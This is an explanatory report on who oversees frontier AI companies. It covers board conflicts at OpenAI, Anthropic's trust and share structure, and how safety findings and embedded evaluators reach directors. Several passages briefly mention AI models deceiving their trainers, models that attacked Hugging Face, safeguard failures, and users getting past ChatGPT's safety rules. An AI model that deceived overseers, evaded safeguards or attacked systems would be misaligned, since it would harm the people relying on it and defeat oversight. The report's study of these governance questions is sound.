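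The jury did not have to choose between the two accounts, because it decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff for a rival company should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. No court has therefore decided whether Zilis breached her duty to OpenAI.

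### Adam D'Angelo's chatbot

Another OpenAI director, Adam D'Angelo, acquired a conflict of interest at almost the same time. He runs Quora, a question-and-answer website. In February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Quora opened its chatbot service, Poe, to everyone. Poe gives users access to models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so Quora was both a customer of OpenAI and a competitor for its users.

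Brockman testified in May 2026 that he had wanted D'Angelo to leave the board, or at least to recuse himself from some of its business. D'Angelo was still a director when Brockman testified. If D'Angelo saw OpenAI's prices or launch dates before other customers did, that could have helped Poe. He might also have preferred that OpenAI not build products that made Poe unnecessary. No public evidence shows that he used confidential information or that the conflict changed a vote.

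Partial recusal seems better suited to this case than removal. Poe relied on other companies' models, so D'Angelo had little use for OpenAI's training methods or safety findings. He could have stayed out of discussions about consumer products and still helped decide whether a model was safe to release. The two would sometimes have been hard to separate, because delaying a model for safety is also a product decision.

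Brockman was not a neutral judge of other directors' conflicts, because he was one of the managers the outside directors were there to oversee. He had argued for keeping Zilis, who was on good terms with the founders, and he testified, without giving a reason, that he had also supported removing Toner. D'Angelo's conflict was real, and Musk did not have a rival company when Brockman defended Zilis, so Brockman's positions may have been consistent. But when an executive objects to a director's outside ties, it is hard to tell from the objection whether the executive is concerned for the company or finds the director inconvenient.

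### A smaller board and a disputed paper

Zilis, Hoffman and Will Hurd left OpenAI's board in 2023, before it dismissed Altman that November. Hoffman also had investments in other AI companies, and Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. Their departures reduced the board to six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

When Zilis and Hoffman resigned, they removed two possible sources of leaks and also changed who could win a board vote. Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting for a board on which most members were not obviously friendly with Altman.

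In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. It described criticism of OpenAI over ChatGPT, including that users could easily get past its safety rules. It contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back Claude to avoid speeding up a race between companies. Altman asked to speak to Toner about the paper. She testified that it worried him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI.

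Toner leaked nothing by publishing criticisms that were already public. It is harder to say whether a director should publicly compare her own company unfavourably with a competitor. Altman had grounds to worry that regulators would give more weight to criticism from a director than from another researcher. But OpenAI's directors served a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity, and Toner's job outside OpenAI was to study the risks of AI. A director who had to stop writing honestly about those risks would be less useful to such a board.

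Her connection to Anthropic was also fairly remote. She had worked for Open Philanthropy, whose former chief was married to Anthropic's president. An Open Philanthropy employee also sat on Anthropic's board. Unlike Karnofsky or Zilis, she had no known family tie to the founder of a rival. Someone who already thought Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI could have written the same paper without any tie to the company.

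### The approach to Anthropic

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman. Toner later testified that no single event had caused the dismissal, and pointed to "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Both cited Altman's conduct, including what he had failed to tell the board, and not Anthropic.

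Over the weekend that followed, while OpenAI's employees were threatening to resign, the board discussed merging with Anthropic. News reports at the time said that the directors had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and combining the two companies, and that he had declined. Sutskever, however, said in his deposition that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He said the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about it, but he said the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. The idea ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

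The directors probably did not dismiss Altman to help a competitor, though critics of the board could read the merger discussion with Anthropic that way. The discussion came after the dismissal, when the board urgently needed a chief executive and a way to keep the organization together. Sutskever, who had written much of the case against Altman, opposed the merger more than any other director. He would have had little reason to object if he had wanted to benefit Anthropic.

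Toner's support for the idea is more ambiguous. She may have already preferred Anthropic, or she may have judged that a merger was the least bad option left. OpenAI's charter also gave her an argument for it, because it commits the organization to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Nobody had shown that Anthropic was close to doing so, but a director of OpenAI could consider helping a rival without betraying the nonprofit's stated purpose. A director of an ordinary company would find helping a rival much harder to defend.

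Sutskever soon reversed his position and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back by the following Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo kept his, although he was the only one of the four who ran a competing product, which is an odd result if the board had feared conflicts with competitors above all.

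### Mike Krieger and Figma

In 2026 there was a tie in the other direction, with an executive of an AI company on the board of a customer. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram and an executive at Anthropic, had joined the board of the design software company Figma in 2025. Figma was a partner of Anthropic and used its Claude models in some features.

Krieger moved to Labs, a team at Anthropic that develops new products, in January 2026. He resigned from Figma's board on April 14, and Figma said in a filing that he had no disagreement with the company. Three days later, Anthropic released Claude Design, which turns a written request into a working prototype of a website or app. *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic Targets the Canvas* (Anochie, 2026) reports that Figma's shares fell nearly 7.5% after the launch.

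Anthropic must have been working on Claude Design while Krieger was still a Figma director, since such a product takes more than three days to build. What he knew about it, and when, is not public. If he knew early, he had a conflict of interest well before April, and he could have dealt with it by staying out of any Figma discussion about AI or future products. If he learned of it late, his resignation may have been prompt. Nothing public shows that he brought Figma's secrets to Anthropic or warned Figma about the launch.

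He also could not easily have told Figma why he needed to leave a meeting about design tools, because the explanation would have hinted at a product that Anthropic had not announced. Directors in this position owe confidentiality to both companies, and even recusing themselves can reveal something about one company to the other.

### Why checks at appointment would have missed most of this

Few of these conflicts existed when the directors took their seats. Anthropic did not exist when Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and Quora had no chatbot when D'Angelo joined. Figma invited Krieger while Anthropic was still its supplier. Zilis is a partial exception, because she already worked for Musk and knew that he had considered building an AI lab inside Tesla. But the twins were born and xAI was founded after her appointment.

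AI companies are unusually prone to these conflicts of interest because they keep entering new markets. A general-purpose model can become a chatbot, a design tool or a search engine with little warning, so a company's customer may become its competitor within a year. Researchers also leave to found rivals, and they often have spouses and friends on the boards of the companies they leave.

The person with the tie was usually best placed to foresee the conflict. D'Angelo presumably knew about Poe before OpenAI's other directors did, and Zilis knew who the father of her children was. Both OpenAI and Figma depended on directors to disclose their conflicts, but the directors who knew most also had the most to lose by doing so. Zilis told her friend that she was "bummed" about leaving because the board seat had let her keep contributing while raising children.

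The boards had also wanted some of these people for their connections. Karnofsky brought OpenAI a large grant, and Zilis could reach Musk when the other founders could not. When such a connection becomes a conflict, it is harder for colleagues to act because they must give up something they value to prevent a harm that may never happen. In these accounts, most directors either kept their full role or left the board. The only compromise mentioned for a tie to a competitor is Brockman's suggestion that D'Angelo recuse himself from some business.

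The public evidence is too uneven to rank the directors by how suspicious their records look. Zilis appears to have the worst record partly because a lawsuit made her texts public, while nobody has published Karnofsky's, D'Angelo's or Krieger's messages in the same detail. Even with her texts, the court record does not make clear what she told Musk while she was a director.

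## How do OpenAI and Anthropic choose and restrict their overseers today?

OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025, two years after its board dismissed Altman, and Anthropic rewrote its charter before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Each company now has a separate body above its board that chooses most or all of the directors. At OpenAI, this body is the OpenAI Foundation. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and its safety committee has recruited a specialist who once worked at OpenAI. At Anthropic, the body is a group of trustees who may not own any part of the company, but none of the current four is known mainly for work on AI.

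### What OpenAI agreed with California

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Before it could turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is registered. Their reviews took about a year. In a memorandum dated October 27, 2025, California's attorney general set conditions for not objecting. Delaware's attorney general completed her review the next day.

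*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation's power over the company's directors and its safety committee's power to halt a release come from the California memorandum. Law professor Ellen Aprill thinks these terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business.

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so its board fills its own vacancies. The Foundation's board also chooses the company's directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft and the other investors own shares in the company but cannot elect anyone to the company's board.

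The OpenAI Foundation has the formal power to replace the company's entire board at any time, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board. Bret Taylor chairs both. To decide whether the company had been reckless, most of the Foundation's directors would have to judge decisions they had helped make.

One advantage of the overlap is that a Foundation director who attends the company's board meetings doesn't have to rely on someone else's summary.

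At least two Foundation directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano attends the company's board as an observer. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security, but they have to weigh both on other business. Kolter has no vote on that other business, so he doesn't have to switch between the two standards.

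A Foundation director who owns no OpenAI shares still faces some financial pressure, because the Foundation owns 26% of the company and gets richer when OpenAI does. Even if the money is for charitable work and enriches no director, a director who cares about that work may be reluctant to delay a profitable model.

### How the safety committee can stop a release

The committee is not the first to decide whether a model is safe. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a release goes through these steps:

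1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The Safety and Security Committee can require changes or halt the release.

The committee can do this even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That is a real power, because the committee can act when it thinks a rule is too weak, without having to prove that anyone broke it.

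OpenAI releases a model unless the committee halts it. If every release needed the committee's approval, its members would have to take a position each time, and they could refuse until they knew enough. Because they can only halt a release, they have to notice a problem in time to act, which depends on what staff tell them.

Outsiders can't easily judge how the committee uses its power. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies like OpenAI are "not required to make very much public." If the committee has never halted a release, it may have found nothing wrong, managers may have fixed problems before it had to act, or it may have deferred to managers.

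### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He knows more about the technical side of AI safety than most company directors do, and he previously held roles at OpenAI, Anthropic's trust and CAISI, the government tester he still advises.

The OpenAI Foundation's announcement covers his work for OpenAI and the government but does not mention Anthropic's trust. The only recusals it lists are his recusals at CAISI from OpenAI matters and model evaluations. It does not list any subject he will avoid at OpenAI.

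The government recusal is broad, but its limits are unclear. Christiano has worked on standards as well as evaluations, and a standard for every AI developer would also affect OpenAI. "OpenAI-related matters" could include such standards or only matters specifically about OpenAI. He can do little for CAISI on frontier AI if the recusal covers such standards, but if it doesn't, a director of OpenAI's parent can advise the government on rules that OpenAI will have to follow.

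A recusal at CAISI also does not affect what he already knows. His knowledge from the trust is more than two years old, and trustees mainly choose directors, so little of it is likely to help OpenAI now. What he learned in government may be more recent. If he took part in tests of other companies' models, he may know of weaknesses those companies have not published. When OpenAI's committee discusses a safeguard, he could keep every confidence and still find it hard to forget that a similar one failed elsewhere.

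The announcement describes Christiano as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". "Independent" here seems to mean willing to disagree rather than free of ties.

His published views support that description. In his personal statement, Christiano put the risk that a rapid acceleration in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs, and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI chose a critic of its industry, whereas companies that recruited stock analysts as directors tended to pick admirers.

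He is only one member of the committee and has no vote on the company's board. But he votes at the Foundation, which chooses the company's directors, so he has more power than the title of observer suggests. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

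Anthropic described its own arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares. The company has five classes of stock, three of which exist only to give their holders a vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
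| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors and can remove them, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders' share outweighs all the Class A shares combined, so the founders in effect choose those three. Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any election of directors.

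According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats, so it can fill only three of the board's seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

The founders' power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the seven founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. A founder could give away 98% of those shares, more than the 80% all seven have pledged, and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

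The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how the share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favoured a candidate, 60% of the founders' 50.1% would go to that candidate too, so the ordinary shareholders would decide the election.

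The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board will then divide into three groups, each serving three-year terms. Shareholders could replace only some of the board each year, which would slow a hostile buyer. The trust's share has no expiry date.

### Who the trustees are

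The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026. The four trustees were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026;
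- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on national security, and who joined in October.

The membership changes quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs, became a trustee in January 2026 but was not on the October list. Two of the four trustees had served less than five months when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

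Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Shareholders have no part in the choice, but Anthropic's managers have some part, because the trustees choose "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when announcing Cuéllar's appointment. Zinner adds that the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, so a manager whom the trust indirectly oversees learns about a prospective trustee before the appointment.

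The founders also helped pick the first trustees, who then chose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about how independent the trustees are. He called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### What "financially disinterested" leaves out

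The prospectus describes the trust as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees", and Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment states that trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. A trustee who votes for a cautious director therefore loses no money if the share price falls. Neither does the trust, because its share carries no claim on profits. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, by contrast, depends heavily on the company it controls.

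The phrase does not by itself rule out shares in a rival, an old friendship with a founder or a partner who works at another lab. A trustee with a large holding in OpenAI could have no financial stake in Anthropic and still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic has addressed ties to rivals in at least one other place. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose their Class E voting stock if they go to work for a competitor.

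The wording also leaves out gifts. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, into a fund that may donate to nonprofits, and the founders have promised to give away most of their own shares. Two of the four trustees run nonprofits, and someone in that position could hope for a large donation without owning any shares. A trustee who wanted to keep donors friendly might hesitate to elect directors whom the founders would dislike. This example illustrates a gap in the wording and is not an allegation against Shah or Fontaine.

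The trustees' expertise is a separate worry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, lists among the main lessons of the prospectus that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees have run large organizations and dealt with national security and economic crises, so they may be very good at judging people, which is most of a trustee's job. They are less well placed to tell whether a director is asking the right questions about a failed safeguard.

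The same is true of the board's safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) describes Liddell as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who later served in the first Trump administration. Narasimhan has useful experience of how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, but both men presumably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to explain the technical evidence.

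### Jay Kreps's resignation

Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data-software company Confluent, resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026 after two years. He held one of the seats the trust fills. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) presumes he had a conflict of interest but offers no evidence beyond the resignation. The guess is plausible, since Anthropic keeps moving into other companies' markets, but people also leave boards because they are busy or want to do something else.

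Kreps's departure ended the majority held by the trust's directors. When Narasimhan joined on April 14, the board had four directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Kreps left a few weeks later, and each side had three until the trust replaced him. Under the charter that applied before the listing, Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

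The trust's main power is to elect directors, and it could have restored its majority at any time by electing one. By October 7, it had gone more than four months without doing so. Perhaps the trustees were searching carefully, or wanted to wait until the prospectus was finished.

### How others can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a defence of the arrangement by lawyers involved in it, described three ways to change the trust's terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. In the early years, before the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees could instead agree on a change with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the terms without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time.

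The lawyers called this last route "a kind of failsafe". Trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters, so without it, trustees who behaved foolishly could do lasting damage. The lawyers also presented the trust as a modest experiment, and it makes sense to leave a way to end an experiment. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that investors could use the same route to remove trustees who were doing their job.

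The listing has changed who could overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now do so together. The lawyers had offered this failsafe as a protection for shareholders, but it now seems to depend largely on the company's leaders and staff, some of whom the board is supposed to supervise.

Suppose the trust's four directors want to delay a new model and the other three do not. The four would win the vote, and the founders couldn't use their 50.1% to stop them because the general vote can't remove directors whom the trust elected. The founders could try to persuade the trustees to replace those directors. If that failed, the founders would need the support of employees to overrule the trust, and those employees might own a lot of stock whose value depended on the model.

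OpenAI's employees helped reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023 without any such rule. Anthropic's arrangement at least gives employees a formal role in such a dispute. That would protect the company if the trust acted unreasonably, but it would also give a popular chief executive a way around the trust when it acted reasonably.

Frazier thinks the structure is hard to change because any change needs substantial agreement among several parties. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Ordinary investors can't apply that pressure by voting, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would also hurt founders and employees.

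### What the trust cannot decide

Accounts differ on the trust's power over particular decisions. In an article that Bilanz carried in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal called the trust opaque and wrote that it could block important company decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus. The prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

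Both accounts could be right if the trust can block only a few exceptional actions. loops found that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. This notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors.

The release of a dangerous model is a more likely test, and OpenAI's rules are clearer here because they specify which committee can stop a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on such a question. Anthropic's board could still overrule them, because it oversees the whole business and can dismiss the chief executive, but it would first have to decide that the release was a matter for the board.

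The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and Anthropic used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on its nominating committee. She can therefore help nominate directors, even though the trust structure was meant to make them independent of commercial pressure. The trust still elects its own four directors, so her influence is probably greatest over the three whom the founders would choose anyway.

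Defenders of the structure can point out that it serves its main purpose of stopping investors from forcing the company to put profit first. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no general vote. The structure does much less to separate the overseers from the founders. That may not matter if the founders remain careful, and the trust will still be there when they leave. The four directors whom the trust elects are the main check on the founders inside the company if they become careless.

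### Companies with ordinary boards

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, have no charity or trust above their boards. Their directors oversee AI alongside much larger or older businesses, such as advertising and rockets. Shareholders can't necessarily replace those directors, because Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX have shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's founders with both men. Such share structures are now common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Google develops models that compete with Claude, but it also owned about 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing. It cannot vote on who joins Anthropic's board, but its directors oversee a company that profits when Anthropic succeeds as well as when Google beats it.

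## Do safety findings reach the overseers, and who else may see them?

Safety findings usually come from the engineers or researchers who run tests. Their managers decide whether to tell the board, and the company decides what outsiders may see and publish. Managers can hold a finding back at almost every step. California law and some of OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators have recently created ways for findings to reach directors with less control by managers, but the public still depends mostly on what companies agree to release.

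### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it gave no examples of what he had failed to tell it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, gave several in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

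Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, describes two incidents that bear more directly on safety. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

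Toner could check Altman's claim because she knew which documents to ask for. The directors had no reason to ask about India, so their legal right to company information was no help until the employee spoke up.

OpenAI disputed the impression she gave. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the board had not dismissed Altman over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT used a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

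WilmerHale's conclusion is about why the directors dismissed Altman. They could have done so because they no longer trusted him and still have missed important safety information. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see what it found about the GPT-4 approvals. Taylor and Summers have a better point about ChatGPT, since managers may honestly have thought that a new way to use an old model was too minor to bring to the board, even though it became the company's most important product within weeks.

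In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. Executives told employees and the board that April but did not tell the public, which learned of the breach from The New York Times more than a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who joined OpenAI after the breach, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with some directors. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. Colleagues who believed his account had a reason not to write to directors with their own concerns.

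### What the safety committee and the trustees receive now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, review managers' decisions and require reports from them. OpenAI's agreement with California allows the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, to attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information that its directors receive. These rights help only after someone has written a report, so Kolter would not have learned through them about the traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May 2026 and did not understand until July.

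The committee will soon also receive findings from Transluce, an outside nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will see the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also complain to the committee directly about restrictions on its work. Managers still decide what Transluce may examine.

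Anthropic's trustees have no power to halt a release, so they need information mainly to judge the directors they elect. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would share any decision they made to release a model with the board and the trust before going ahead. They would also share the report on the model's dangerous capabilities and any feedback from inside and outside the company. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

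Under that promise, the trustees would get more than a one-line summary, but the papers would arrive after managers had decided. A trustee would also need enough technical knowledge to notice a weak argument in the capability report.

### Auditors who report to the board

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes giving directors a source of information inside the company that does not answer to its managers. The internal audit function would be a permanent team that examines whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

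The proposal follows the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. At an AI company it might work like this:

1. The engineers who build and release a model are responsible for managing its risks.
2. Safety, security and compliance specialists help the engineers and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors, who do neither job, check whether the engineers and specialists are doing theirs, and tell the board.

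The engineers at Lab A mistook a safeguard failure for a glitch in the test and never wrote it up. An auditor would probably not repeat the test, but could ask for every unexplained result from the past three months, pick twenty and find out what staff had done about them. If staff had done nothing about most of them, the board would learn that it could not rely on the company's test reports, even if nobody had yet understood the safeguard failure.

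Schuett adds that whistleblowers could take complaints to auditors. He also acknowledges that auditors would slow work down, that managers could win them over, and that the benefits depend on whether auditors can recognize a bad practice. Recognizing bad practices may be the hardest problem for an AI company to solve, because few auditors understand how to train or test a model. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but these mostly concern finance and information technology, where auditors know what to look for.

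The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, whose rules apply to Anthropic, does not. Even when a company has internal auditors, they might examine only its accounts.

Few AI companies have promised this kind of check in their published safety policies. In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median score of 20% for risk governance, which covers board oversight, audit, decision-making, risk culture and transparency. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every point would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in any other area, which suggests that companies could improve a good deal by adopting practices their competitors have already described. Most of the policies also left unclear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model or who can veto it. Only Anthropic described in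 detail a role like that of a dedicated risk officer.

### What embedded assessors may see and publish

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the models that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive the people who train them, also points out that a model can do serious damage inside a company long before customers use it. To catch this, an evaluator needs training records, internal models and conversations with staff.

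In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do.

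A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The table compares the main terms.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can publish |
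|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Material in categories set in advance; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models and training records | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Two reports, with limits on what employees told it |
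| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Confidential information | Its assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a few models, at least one of them unreleased, and selected internal tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Confidential information | Lessons from its work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

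OpenAI's agreements give evaluators less access than Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

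The rule about approved employees matters because someone with bad news may not want the company to know they are sharing it. The rule could also keep an evaluator from learning what to request. For example, an evaluator who has only the official list of tests would not know to ask about a strange test result from May that an employee might have mentioned.

Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer says that a safeguard failed, Apollo would have to find the test records or ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, though perhaps not that it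 was a failed safeguard. The rule does have a legitimate use, since employees can be wrong and a company should have the chance to correct a mistake.

Apollo Research can generally describe the conditions and limits of its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Transluce has a similar right and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

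The ban on Transluce publishing results about unreleased models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Apollo argues that evaluators should be embedded because some of the worst risks appear in such models. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the ban, since the results would show rivals what it is building. The Safety and Security Committee will at least receive the results. If a serious problem appears in an unreleased model, the committee's members may be the only people outside management who can act on it.

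### When the public gets the conclusion without the evidence

METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic remove any passage or block publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

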